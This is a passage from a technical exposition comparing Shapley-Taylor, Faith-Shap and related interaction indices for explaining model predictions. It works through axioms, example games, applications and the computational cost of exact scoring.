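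If r is at most k, the only group left is R itself, and efficiency gives it a score of 1. If r is larger than k, the groups left are the C(r, k) groups of size k inside R. Symmetry makes their scores equal and efficiency makes them add up to 1, so each score is 1/C(r, k). These are the Shapley-Taylor scores, and they are the only ones that satisfy the axioms.

The index satisfies the axioms. It is linear in v because it averages discrete derivatives, which are themselves linear in v. Averaging over all orderings treats the features alike, which gives symmetry. For the dummy axiom, the derivative of a group that contains i is the derivative of the rest of the group with i present minus the same derivative with i absent. If i adds the same amount in every context, these two derivatives are equal whenever the group has other members, so the group scores 0. Efficiency follows from the count of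 orderings above, because in every unanimity game a single group receives all the credit in each ordering. The interaction distribution axiom holds because a group smaller than k gets its Möbius coefficient, and in a unanimity game that coefficient is 0 for every group except R.

The dummy axiom applies to features that have no effect on v, and these may differ from the features that the model ignores. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that a feature the model never uses gets a score of 0 if v replaces missing features with values drawn independently of the remaining ones. This is not guaranteed if v instead averages over inputs that are likely given the remaining features, because an unused feature can then change v by carrying information about a feature that the model does use. The index cannot correct for this, because it is computed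 only from the values of v.

### The Taylor series

A Taylor series expresses a function's value at one point through its derivatives at another. If h is a smooth function of one variable, then

h(1) − h(0) = h′(0) + h″(0)/2! + … + h^(k−1)(0)/(k − 1)! + remainder,

remainder = ∫ [(1 − t)^(k−1) / (k − 1)!] × h^(k)(t) dt, from t = 0 to 1.

Here h^(k) is the kth derivative. The equation is exact when the remainder is included. To apply it to a prediction, we set h(t) = g(t, …, t), where g is the multilinear extension. Then h(t) is the expected output when each feature is present with probability t, so h(0) = v(∅) and h(1) = v(N). The left side of the equation is therefore the total the scores must add up to for efficiency to hold.

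The jth derivative of h is a sum of derivatives of g over all sequences of j features. Sequences that repeat a feature contribute nothing, because g is linear in each variable. Each group of j different features appears in j! sequences, which cancels the division by j! in the series. At t = 0, the derivative of g for a group S is the Möbius coefficient a(S), so the term of order j in the series is the sum of a(S) over all groups of size j. For groups smaller than k, a(S) is the Shapley-Taylor score of S.

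In the remainder, each group of size k appears in k! sequences, but the division is only by (k − 1)!, so a factor of k is left over:

remainder = Σ ∫ k(1 − t)^(k−1) × δ_S g(t, …, t) dt, over all groups S of size k,

where δ_S g is the derivative of g with respect to every feature in S. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that each integral in this sum is the score of its group. As before, it is enough to check unanimity games. If R has r members and contains S, the multilinear extension is the product of the r probabilities, and differentiating it for the k members of S leaves t^(r−k). The integral of k(1 − t)^(k−1) t^(r−k) from 0 to 1 is 1/C(r, k), as required.

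For the AND game, h(t) = t³. At k = 2, both h(0) and h′(0) are 0, so the remainder is the whole output. Each pair gets the integral of 2(1 − t) × t from 0 to 1, which is 2 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 1/3.

Random arrival times show why the orderings and the integral agree. If each feature's arrival time is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the features arrive in random order. The first of the k members of S arrives at time t with probability density k(1 − t)^(k−1), and by then each feature outside S has arrived with probability t. The expected derivative of S at time t is therefore δ_S g(t, …, t). Averaging this over the first member's arrival time gives the remainder integral.

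The density also gives small contexts most of the weight. For k = 2 it falls in a straight line from 2 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1, so three quarters of the weight lies below t = 1/2. For k = 3 the share is seven eighths. The Shapley interaction index integrates the same derivative with a constant weight of 1 for every group size.

In numerical work, people usually truncate a Taylor series by dropping the remainder and accepting some error. The Shapley-Taylor index instead divides the remainder among the groups of size k, so the scores always add up exactly. If no group larger than k has a joint effect, the remainder is the sum of the Möbius coefficients at size k, and the scores rebuild v on every mask. Otherwise, the remainder may contain most of the prediction, as it does in the AND game, and the scores at size k don't separate the groups' own effects from those of larger groups.

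The series also starts at the empty mask, the point farthest from the input whose prediction we want to explain. At k = 2, a patch that raises a class score in an almost empty picture but lowers it in the complete one therefore gets a positive single score, and its negative effect appears only in its pair scores. Someone who reads only the single scores would wrongly conclude that the patch raises the class score in the complete picture.

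Dhamdhere and colleagues also ask whether the same expansion could apply directly to a model with continuous inputs, using the model's second derivatives to score pairs. One obstacle they name is that they had no counterpart of the interaction distribution axiom to prove uniqueness. Another is that second derivatives may not be well defined in networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

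### From the Shapley value to the Möbius coefficients

At k = 1, there are no smaller groups, so every score is a feature's average contribution over all orderings, which is the Shapley value. The closed form gives the same value because its weight, 1/(d × C(d − 1, |T|)), equals the Shapley weight, |T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d!. The weight k(1 − t)^(k−1) is 1 for every t, so the remainder integral becomes Owen's integral along the diagonal. The interaction distribution axiom has no groups to restrict, so the four original axioms are enough for single features.

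When k = d, the only group of size k is the full set N. Its only context is the empty mask, so every score is a Möbius coefficient. The order of explanation k thus determines how much of the Möbius decomposition appears separately and how much the index combines into the scores of the largest groups.

### The three applications

Dhamdhere and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical, but they tried the index on three models with k = 2. The first was a convolutional network that rates the sentiment of film reviews. In 100 test sentences, they scored pairs drawn from the words that a method needing less computation had marked as influential, and they reported five pairs with notable scores. Each score is a fraction of the change in output from the empty sentence to the full one.

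| Review | Pair score | The authors' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" | 0.778 | Negation |
| "Watching these eccentrics is both inspiring and pure joy" | 0.1 | "Both" intensifies "inspiring" |
| "A crisp psychological drama", followed by more praise | 0.48 | "Crisp" counts for more at the start of a review |
| "With three excellent principal singers", followed by more praise | −0.224 | The joint effect opposes the words' separate effects |
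| A line crediting a named director with a "terrific effort" | −0.545 | Sentiment in the third person counts for less |

The negation is the clearest result, and the network passes the paper's negation test on that sentence. But a pair's score at k = 2 also includes the pair's shares of larger groups, so the 0.778 may not come from the two words alone.

The other interpretations are more speculative. In the "crisp" example, the interaction is between "crisp" and "A", a word whose individual score is almost zero, and the authors infer that the network responds to the position of "crisp" at the start of the review. Moving the phrase to the middle of a review would test this, but they don't report doing so. They also chose the examples because the interactions were interesting, so the table shows what the index can find, but not how often its large scores correspond to something a linguist would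 recognize.

The second model was a random forest, an average of many decision trees, that predicts house prices in Boston. The dataset has 13 features and 506 entries, 385 for training and 121 for testing. Thirteen features give only 8,192 masks, few enough to apply the closed form to all the features. Removing a feature meant replacing it with its average in the training data.

Most of the influential pairs were substitutes, meaning that the joint effect had the opposite sign to the separate effects. When the predicted price was below average, for example, the single scores were negative and the pair scores positive. The paper suggests that this happens because the features are correlated. If two features both indicate a cheap neighbourhood, either one lowers the predicted price, but adding the other lowers it by less than it would have done alone. This explanation is plausible, but the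 paper doesn't test it. The pattern is the broadest of the empirical findings because it covers a whole dataset instead of a few selected sentences.

The third model, QANet, answers questions by selecting a passage from a paragraph. Earlier work had examined whether such models ignore important words in the question, but hadn't identified which words in the paragraph those words match. Pair scores can show these matches. In one example, "percentage" in the question interacted with "percent" in the paragraph, and in another, "total touchdowns" interacted with the same phrase. Single-feature scores could have marked all of these words as important without showing which ones worked together. Both examples involve nearly identical wording, so they don't show whether the method would detect a match between different words with the same meaning.

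None of the three applications used images, although the paper mentions the filters that networks build from pixels as a reason to expect strong interactions.

A later extension did include image classification, but for models that take graphs as input. In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) treat the nodes of a graph as the features. They keep the Shapley-Taylor formula but change the value function. If a mask splits the graph into disconnected pieces, its value is the sum of the model's outputs on those pieces. The model therefore never receives a disconnected graph, which may not have appeared in its training data, and it only has to be run on connected sets of nodes. If every node is connected to every other, the result is the ordinary Shapley-Taylor index.

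Their explanation method, MAGE, uses the resulting pair scores to search for connected groups of nodes that strongly raise or lower a prediction. They compared it with seven other methods on ten datasets covering molecules, images and sentiment, and report explanation accuracy up to 27.55% higher than the best competitor. The comparison tests the whole method, including the new value function and the search, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the Shapley-Taylor formula.

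## Where the indices disagree on the same games

The Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap both satisfy linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that if a model has no joint effects among more than k features, both indices recover its effects exactly at order k, and so give the same scores. The n-Shapley values, the corrected form of the Shapley interaction index, do too. Any disagreement therefore comes from joint effects among more than k features, which have no score of their own and are included in the scores of smaller groups.

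### A cross term among three features

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared their index with the older one on the model

v = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c x₁x₂x₃,

where each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Each feature adds 1 on its own, and the three together add a further c. At k = 2 they expected every single feature to score 1 and the three pairs to share c equally. The Shapley-Taylor index does exactly this, giving each pair c/3.

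Faith-Shap treats the scores as a formula for v. The formula's output on a mask is v(∅) plus the scores of all groups whose features are present. Faith-Shap scores are the ones that match v exactly on the empty and full masks and have the smallest weighted sum of squared errors on the rest. A mask that keeps s of the d features has a weight proportional to 1 / (s(d − s) × C(d, s)), so with three features the six remaining masks have equal weight. By symmetry, each single feature has the same score, 1 + q, and each pair has the same score, p. Matching the full mask requires 3q + 3p = c, so p = c/3 − q. The fit is then off by q on each mask with one feature, and by 2q + p = q + c/3 on each mask with two. The total squared error, 3q² + 3(q + c/3)², is smallest at q = −c/6, so each single feature scores 1 − c/6 and each pair scores c/2.

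The total squared error is c²/6 for Faith-Shap and c²/3 for Shapley-Taylor, where q = 0. With c = 6, the Shapley-Taylor scores are 1 and 2, the Faith-Shap scores are 0 and 3, and adding up the scores of the groups present gives these outputs:

| Features present | Model | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Three | 9 | 9 | 9 |

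Shapley-Taylor is exact for one feature and off by 2 for two features, while Faith-Shap is off by 1 in both cases. To get this better overall fit, Faith-Shap gives each feature an individual score of 0, even though adding a feature raises the output by at least 1 in every context. If c is larger than 6, the individual scores are negative.

Dhamdhere and colleagues made the same complaint about the older index, after correcting its single scores with the formula that the n-Shapley values use at k = 2. The 2020 paper prints the result as 1 − c/3, but its own definition gives 1 − c/6. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1 + c/3 and belongs to two pairs that score c/2 each, so its corrected score is

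1 + c/3 − ½ × (c/2 + c/2) = 1 − c/6.

Adding up the scores confirms this. With 1 − c/6, they total 3(1 − c/6) + 3c/2 = 3 + c, as efficiency requires, whereas 1 − c/3 would give 3 + c/2. The published version has the same error. With the corrected formula, the single scores become negative when c exceeds 6, not 3, as the paper states. The complaint still stands, and it applies equally to Faith-Shap, whose scores for this model are identical to the corrected ones.

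The corrected scores do not always match Faith-Shap's. In a four-way AND at k = 2, the corrected scores are −1/4 for single features and 1/3 for pairs, while Faith-Shap gives −1/5 and 3/10. The values are close because, as *HyperSHAP* (2025) notes, the corrected scores have a fitting property similar to Faith-Shap's.

### A majority vote

In a three-feature majority vote, the output is 1 if at least two features are present and 0 otherwise. Each pair has a Möbius coefficient of 1, and the triple has a coefficient of 1 − 3 = −2. At k = 2, Shapley-Taylor gives single features 0 and divides the −2 equally among the pairs, so each pair scores 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

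For Faith-Shap we reuse the previous calculation with c = −2, because the pairs' own effects fit exactly and only the triple's effect has to be spread over the single features and pairs. Each single feature scores 2/6 = 1/3 and each pair scores 1 − 1 = 0. A model in which the three features don't interact and each adds 1/3 would have the same scores. The total squared error is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for Shapley-Taylor.

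The older index also gives each pair 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this "unexpected", since a majority takes exactly two features. Their objection applies just as well to Faith-Shap. The zero is an average of two opposite effects. If the third feature is absent, the pair's discrete derivative is 1, because neither feature forms a majority without the other. If the third is present, either feature completes the majority, so the derivative is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The older index and Faith-Shap weight these two contexts equally. Shapley-Taylor gives the empty context a weight of 2/3, so the pair scores 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

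This positive score looks more sensible than 0, but Shapley-Taylor scores the three-way AND identically, giving 0 to each single feature and 1/3 to each pair. A reader with only those scores can't tell whether the model needs two features or all three. Faith-Shap distinguishes the two models, since its scores for the AND are −1/6 for each single feature and 1/2 for each pair. Whenever all features are interchangeable, the Shapley-Taylor single scores at k = 2 depend only on the output with one feature. Efficiency then fixes the pair scores from the output with all features, so the outputs in between have no influence.

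Dhamdhere and colleagues also find the older index's score of −2 for the triple hard to interpret. That score is the triple's Möbius coefficient, so Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap also give the triple −2 at k = 3, and they give each pair 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues further object that, as the number of voters grows, the older index's scores for all groups add up to totals that alternate in sign and grow in magnitude. This objection does not apply to Faith-Shap, because it satisfies efficiency, which rules out such totals.

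### Eleven workers

Tsai and colleagues designed two games to show the weaknesses of Shapley-Taylor. In one, eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two. Each worker contributes 1, and each pair of workers loses p on average because the two may fail to cooperate. A team of s workers therefore earns s − p × s(s − 1)/2 if s is at least 2, and nothing otherwise.

*Faith-Shap: The Faithful Shapley Interaction Index* argues that a good explanation should give each worker a score near 1 and each pair a score near −p. Giving each worker a score of 0 would be correct for someone working alone, but it would ignore what that person adds to a team. The table gives the paper's results at k = 2 for this game and for the wind-turbine game described below. Each cell lists the score of a single player, then the score of a pair. Faith-Banzhaf is a variant of Faith-Shap that gives every mask the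 same weight and does not satisfy efficiency.

| Index | Workers, p = 0.1 | Workers, p = 0.2 | Wind turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 and 0.1 | 0 and 0 | 3 and −0.29 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 and −0.091 | 0.95 and −0.191 | 1.20 and 0.07 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and −0.1 | 1.55 and −0.12 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 0.51 and −0.113 | 0.009 and −0.213 | 1.65 and 0.09 |
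| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 and −0.113 | 1.08 and −0.213 | 1.19 and 0.09 |

At p = 0.1, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair a positive score, although every pair of workers costs the team money. This happens because of the rule that a lone worker earns nothing. If a lone worker earned 1 instead, the game would have no effects beyond pairs, and both Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap would give exactly 1 to each worker and −0.1 to each pair. The rule changes the payoff for only 11 of the 2,048 possible teams. It moves the Faith-Shap scores slightly, to 0.95 and −0.091, but the Shapley-Taylor scores to 0 and 0.1.

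At p = 0.2, the full team earns 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0, and every Shapley-Taylor score is 0. A game in which every team earns 0 would have the same scores, but in this game a team of five earns 3. Faith-Shap's scores for that team's members and pairs add up to 2.86. For the full team, they also add up to 0, because the eleven single scores total 10.5 and the 55 pair scores total −10.5.

Efficiency and symmetry can also make every Faith-Shap score 0. At k = 1, Faith-Shap equals the Shapley value, which is 0 for every worker when p = 0.2. At k = 2, it avoids this problem only because positive single scores can offset negative pair scores. Shapley-Taylor fixes the single scores at 0 here, so efficiency and symmetry force the pair scores to be 0 too.

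Tsai and colleagues also criticize the Banzhaf interaction index here. At p = 0.2, it gives individuals scores close to 0 and pairs negative scores, which suggests that teams can only lose money, even though every team of two to ten people earns some.

The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the game's only irregularity is in the masks that determine the Shapley-Taylor single scores. On those masks Shapley-Taylor is right and Faith-Shap is badly wrong, giving 0.95 for a lone worker who earns nothing. In the plots by Tsai and colleagues, Shapley-Taylor matches the payoff exactly only for teams of zero, one or eleven, while Faith-Shap comes close for every team size except a team of one.

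### Wind turbines

In the other game, a family of eleven owns one wind turbine, and each member can choose to manage a turbine. Each turbine brings in 3 units. Building x turbines costs x + 2 log(x + 1), so the cost per turbine falls as the family builds more. If only one member participates, they use the existing turbine at no cost, so v is 3.

The formula that Tsai and colleagues print for larger groups has a sign error. It subtracts the logarithm from the building cost, while their text adds it. Their scores match the text, which means s members earn 3s − s − 2 log(s + 1). The whole family therefore earns 17.03, or 1.55 per member, while the printed formula would give 2.45 per member.

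Tsai and colleagues expected a positive interaction because of the falling costs. Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.07, while Shapley-Taylor gives −0.29 and the older index −0.12. The signs differ because a pair's discrete derivative is negative in the empty context and positive in every other context. Two members together earn only 1.80, less than the 3 that one member earns alone, because they have to pay for building. The derivative in the empty context is therefore 1.80 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −4.20.

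The sign of a pair's score thus depends on how much weight the index gives the empty context. That weight is about 18% under Shapley-Taylor, 10% under the Shapley interaction index, 4.5% under Faith-Shap and 0.2% under the Banzhaf interaction index. All four indices correctly average the same derivatives, but they use different weights, so one exceptional context is enough to change the sign.

Faith-Shap again fits intermediate groups better. Six members earn 8.11, and their scores add up to 8.23 under Faith-Shap and 13.64 under Shapley-Taylor. But for one member, Shapley-Taylor gives the correct value, 3, while Faith-Shap gives 1.20.

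### What a single feature's score should describe

Dhamdhere and colleagues hold that a small group's score should describe only that group's own effect. Tsai and colleagues reply that a Shapley value accounts for every context a feature can appear in, so the scores for single features in a longer explanation should do the same.

The workers game favors Faith-Shap, because a manager choosing a team learns little from a score of 0 for each worker. The cross-term model favors Shapley-Taylor, because each feature adds 1 by itself and only the Shapley-Taylor scores show this.

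A Faith-Shap single score is a coefficient in a fitted formula, so its meaning depends on the pair scores next to it. It is not the feature's average effect across contexts, which is the Shapley value. In the cross-term model, the Shapley value is 1 + c/3, which rises with c, while the Faith-Shap single score is 1 − c/6, which falls. A Shapley-Taylor single score can be understood on its own, as the effect of adding one feature to an empty input. Neither score measures how much a feature matters on average, so the Shapley value remains the better choice for that purpose.

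### Dividing one output or fitting all of them

Tsai and colleagues want the scores to reproduce v as closely as possible for every subset of features. Shapley-Taylor guarantees only that the scores add up to the change in output from the empty input to the full one.

The more modest aim is defensible, because someone who asks why a model rejected a loan application wants an account of that decision and has no obvious interest in what the model would do with half the application missing. Masked inputs can also be unlike anything in the training data, so a close fit to them may partly describe how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. But Shapley-Taylor depends on masked inputs too, and its scores for single features come from the most heavily masked ones. Efficiency alone also allows many ways to divide the output.

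A practical advantage of fit is that users can measure it. *HyperSHAP*, which explains how the settings of a training run affect a model's performance, uses Faith-Shap for this reason. It reports the share of the variation in v that the scores capture at each k, with masks weighted as in Faith-Shap. In its experiments, joint effects among larger groups of settings were present but did not dominate. A user who finds a poor fit knows that k is too small. The total of the Shapley-Taylor scores can't be used for this check, because they add up correctly however much of v they miss.

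The indices can disagree even when Faith-Shap fits the game well. Bordt and von Luxburg's result guarantees agreement only when there are no effects beyond order k. In the workers game at p = 0.1, Faith-Shap captures about 96% of the weighted variation across all masks except the empty and full ones, yet the Shapley-Taylor pair scores have the opposite sign.

There is also no accepted outside test for choosing between the two aims. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* reports that the many metrics for explanation quality give conflicting results about which explanation is best.

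### Which masks should count most

An index chosen to fit v depends on how much weight each mask gets. Tsai and colleagues proved that if every mask has a finite weight, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom leave a family of weightings with two free parameters. Adding 2-efficiency gives all masks equal weight, which produces Faith-Banzhaf. Requiring efficiency instead makes the weights of the empty and full masks infinite, which together with the other axioms produces Faith-Shap.

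Faith-Shap gives small and large masks more weight than medium-sized ones. In the workers game, the 11 teams of one together have three times the weight of the 462 teams of five. Faith-Banzhaf weights every team equally, so the teams of five together count 42 times as much as the teams of one. It therefore fits the medium-sized teams closely, but by its scores a team with no workers would earn −0.24.

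The case for Faith-Shap's weights is that they follow from axioms many people already accept for single features. But those axioms concern how to divide credit and don't account for which masked inputs matter to the user. With 196 image patches and k = 2, contexts that contain at least 175 of the other 194 patches get about 3% of the weight in a Faith-Shap pair score, compared with 1% in Shapley-Taylor and 10% in the Shapley interaction index. If a user wants to know how two patches interact in a nearly intact picture, all three scores mostly reflect how they interact when more of the picture is masked.

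An alternative, the Archipelago score described in *InstaSHAP*, uses only the two extreme contexts. It averages a group's discrete derivative in the empty context with its derivative when all other features are present. *InstaSHAP* reports that this average is surprisingly good at detecting interactions that either derivative alone would miss. But the average can still hide an interaction. In the three-feature majority vote, the two derivatives are 1 and −1, so each pair scores 0. In the wind-turbine game, they are −4.20 and 0.02, so the average is strongly negative even though the interaction is positive in every context but one.

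### What a negative pair score leaves open

Some ambiguities remain even when all the indices agree. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares two models with two features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One model outputs 1 if either feature is above 0.5, and the other outputs 1 only if both are. To remove a feature, Oh replaces it with random values from the data and averages the output.

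When both features are high in the "either" model, v is 0.75 with both removed and 1 for the other three masks, so the pair scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. The features are substitutes, because either one is enough. When feature 1 is high and feature 2 is low in the "both" model, v is 0.25 with both removed, 0.5 with feature 1 alone, and 0 for the other two masks. The pair again scores 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25, but here feature 2 blocks feature 1.

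With only two features, there are no larger effects to spread, so Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and the older index all give the pair −0.25. At k = 2, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap also give feature 1 a single score of 0.25 in both models. Only feature 2's single score differs between the models, at 0.25 when the features are substitutes and −0.25 when feature 2 blocks feature 1.

Oh tested how much this matters on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks fitted to synthetic data with known rules. A procedure that used only feature 1's single score and the pair's n-Shapley value never identified substitution or blocking correctly, and its overall accuracy across five kinds of behaviour was about 50%. When the procedure also used the sign of the other features' combined scores, overall accuracy rose to 88–91%, and it identified 89% of substitution cases and 73% of blocking cases.

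## What exact computation costs, from table columns to pixels

The games compared so far have at most eleven players, so a computer can list all their masks instantly. Most inputs to real models have more features, and every added feature doubles the number of masks.

### Why one pair needs every mask

At k = 2, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index all score a pair by averaging its discrete derivative over contexts, which are the subsets of the other d − 2 features. There are 2^(d − 2) contexts, and each derivative takes four model outputs, one for each state of the pair. Every mask combines one state of the pair with one context, so scoring a single pair uses each mask exactly once, for a total of 4 × 2^(d − 2) = 2^d outputs. The same is true of a larger group of k features, which takes 2^k outputs in each of 2^(d − k) contexts.

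Scoring one pair of features exactly takes as many model evaluations as scoring every pair, because all the pairs use the same outputs. The remaining arithmetic is fast. For 25 features, computing all the Möbius coefficients from those outputs takes about 420 million subtractions, which a laptop can do in a few seconds at most.

An exact method that can only run the model must run it on every mask, because every context has a positive weight and a different output on any one mask would change the score. The change may be tiny. With 196 patches, a context that contains half of the other patches has a weight of about 4 × 10^−60 in a Shapley-Taylor pair score. This is why estimates from sampled masks can be good even when an exact calculation is impossible.

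The lower-order Shapley-Taylor scores don't require evaluating every subset. At k = 2, a single feature scores v(i) − v(∅), so computing all the single scores takes d + 1 evaluations, or 197 for 196 patches. Tsai and colleagues call these scores trivial to compute and leave them out when they compare how quickly sampling can estimate each index. Because of efficiency, one more evaluation, v(N), gives the sum of all the pair scores. So 198 evaluations are enough to find the average of the 19,110 pair scores, and the rest of the 2^196 only determine how the total is divided among the pairs.

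Faith-Shap has no such inexpensive part. At k = 2, the closed form that Tsai and colleagues derive simplifies to

FS(i) = a(i) − Σ [2(r − 2) / (r(r + 1))] × a(R), over all groups R of two or more features that contain i,

FS(ij) = Σ [6 / (r(r + 1))] × a(R), over all groups R that contain i and j,

where r is the number of features in R. Even a single feature's score includes the coefficient of the full set, which is itself a sum over all 2^d masks.

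### How quickly the count grows

At an assumed rate of 1,000 model evaluations per second, running every mask takes this long:

| Features | Masks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 table columns | 65,536 | about a minute |
| 25 table columns | 34 million | about 9 hours |
| 49 patches (7 by 7) | 6 × 10^14 | about 18,000 years |
| 196 patches (14 by 14) | 10^59 | about 3 × 10^48 years |
| 50,176 pixels (224 by 224) | about 10^15,104 | about 10^15,094 years |

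Published exact scores are for input sizes near the top of this table. Tsai and colleagues evaluated every mask for 15-word reviews and for a marketing dataset with 17 columns to get reference values for their experiments. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that evaluating every mask took too much computation even for sentences, so they scored only preselected words.

Faster hardware helps very little. At 1,000 evaluations per second, a machine can handle 26 features in a day. A machine a thousand times faster could handle 36, and one a million times faster could handle 46, which is still fewer than the 49 cells in the 7 by 7 grid.

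The choice of v can also multiply the computing time. If v averages the output over 100 reference inputs, each mask takes 100 model evaluations, and the 16 columns take almost two hours instead of a minute. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) used 100 reference inputs to test an optimized program that computes exact Shapley values by listing every mask. Their networks for tabular data were small enough to run far faster than assumed in the table, and the program finished within seconds on datasets with up to 2^20 masks. On datasets with more masks, it ran out of memory on a 48 GB graphics processor.

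### The size of the answer

The number of scores is a separate problem. An image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs and 1,235,780 triples. Its pixels form about 1.26 billion pairs, which take 10 GB to store, and 21 trillion triples. Hasegawa and Okada (2025), in *Interaction Tensor SHAP*, point out that any algorithm that writes down every score up to order k needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as d^k. Unlike 2^d, this is manageable for patches at k = 2. But 19,110 scores are too many to read for one picture, so in practice users look at the largest ones or combine them.

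Users who fit Faith-Shap's scores to v by regression, instead of using the closed form, must also solve a system of linear equations. For 196 patches at k = 2, the unknowns are one constant, 196 single scores and 19,110 pair scores, or 19,307 in all. A dense matrix with a row and a column for each unknown takes about 3 GB, which an ordinary workstation can handle. At k = 3 the matrix takes about 13 terabytes, and for pixels at k = 2 about 13 exabytes. Its entries are easy to compute, because each depends only on how many distinct features two groups contain in total. The model's outputs on the 2^d masks appear on the other side of the equations. Sampling masks reduces the number of outputs needed but leaves the matrix the same size.

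### Models without large joint effects

Exact computation becomes feasible when v is known in advance to have low order. Tsai and colleagues define the order of a value function as the size of the largest group with a nonzero Möbius coefficient. If v has order 3, the coefficients of single features, pairs and triples determine v, and computing them requires only the masks that keep at most three features. For 196 patches, that is 1,255,087 evaluations, or 21 minutes at the rate assumed above. Order 4 takes about 17 hours. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) similarly assumes that larger groups have no effect, which leaves d(d + 1)/2 parameters at order 2 and d(d² + 5)/6 at order 3.

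A single rule can greatly raise a game's order, however. Tsai and colleagues list their own workers game as an example of order 2, but its rule that a lone worker earns nothing raises the order to 11. The rule gives every group of three or more workers a nonzero coefficient, including −3 for each triple, 4 for each group of four, and −11 for the full team.

There is little reason to expect an image classifier to have only low-order interactions. A network that recognizes a cat once enough of it is visible behaves roughly like a vote with a threshold, and even a three-feature majority vote has a coefficient of −2 for the triple. The calculation for order 3 would also use only images with at most three visible patches, which show almost nothing recognizable. A user can test the low-order assumption by comparing the sum of all the computed coefficients with v(N). A mismatch disproves the assumption,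 but the two values can also match when it is false.

### Tree ensembles

Decision trees can have large joint effects and still allow exact computation. If a tree's splits test which features are present, the path to each leaf requires some features to be present and others to be absent. A leaf that predicts c when feature 1 is present and feature 2 is absent contributes c × x₁ × (1 − x₂) = c x₁ − c x₁x₂ to the multilinear extension, so its Möbius coefficients are c for feature 1 and −c for the pair.

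A tree trained on ordinary data fits this description when v replaces missing features with fixed values. If a feature's original value and its replacement follow different branches at a split, the split tests whether the feature is present. Otherwise, the feature doesn't matter at that split.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, turn this into a formula for the exact score of any group in a tree. It applies to any index that is a weighted sum of Möbius coefficients whose weights depend only on group sizes, including Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. Computing one score takes a single pass through the tree. A group whose features never occur together on a path scores 0, so a tree with 64 leaves, each reached by six splits, has at most 64 × 15 = 960 pairs with a nonzero score. If an ensemble sums the outputs of its trees,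 a group's score in the ensemble is the sum of its scores in the trees, by linearity.

The formula needs less computation because the list of leaves describes v completely. A neural network has no such list, and an equivalent tree could need exponentially many leaves in d. Thies and colleagues therefore apply their formula to a tree fitted to the network's outputs, so the scores are exact for the tree but only approximate for the network.

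### Graph networks with a limited reach

A graph neural network processes nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule, and in each layer every node receives information only from its neighbours. After three layers, a node's representation depends only on its neighbourhood, the nodes at most three steps away. In *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) prove that if the network then combines these representations linearly, a group of nodes can have a nonzero Möbius coefficient only if the whole group lies within a single node's neighbourhood. The number of model evaluations their method needs grows exponentially with the size of these neighbourhoods instead of the whole graph. For a molecule with 30 atoms, it needs 7,693 evaluations instead of about a billion. They also found that joint effects spread beyond the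 neighbourhoods when the final stage is a deeper, nonlinear network.

The result nearly covers some image classifiers, but their neighbourhoods are usually too large for it to reduce the number of masks much. Convolutional networks work locally, and many end by averaging over positions and applying a linear layer to get the class's raw score. If each position depended only on a 3 by 3 block of patches, 196 positions would require at most 196 × 512, or about 100,000, masks. But in a deep convolutional network, each final position usually depends on most or all of the image, and in a standard vision transformer every patch can influence every other from the first layer on. Explaining the class's probability instead of its raw score would also make the final step nonlinear.

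### Tensor networks

The model's outputs on all masks form a tensor, a table with d yes-or-no indices. A tensor train stores this table as a chain of small matrices. Each feature has one matrix for being present and another for being absent, and multiplying the matrices that match S in order gives v(S). With 10 by 10 matrices, 196 features need about 39,000 numbers instead of 10^59. Summing v over all masks is also easy, because we can add each feature's two matrices and then multiply the 196 sums in order.

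Hasegawa and Okada prove that for any fixed k, the weights of the Shapley-Taylor index can be written in the same chain form. If the model is a tensor train, multiplying along the chain gives the exact scores, and with enough parallel processors the time grows only with the square of the logarithm of d. For tensor networks of arbitrary shape, they show that computing the exact scores is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

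*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* computes Shapley interaction scores through the multilinear extension g. When every feature has the same probability t of being present, a pair's derivative of g is a polynomial in t of degree at most d − 2, so its values at d − 1 points determine it. Integrating the polynomial gives the score. For a group of size k, the obvious method needs 2^k evaluations of g at each point. The paper needs only one, in which each feature in the group enters as the difference between its present and absent states. An ordinary classifier can't use this shortcut because it can only compute g at the corners, where every feature is fully present or absent, while at a point such as t = 1/2, g is an average over all masks.

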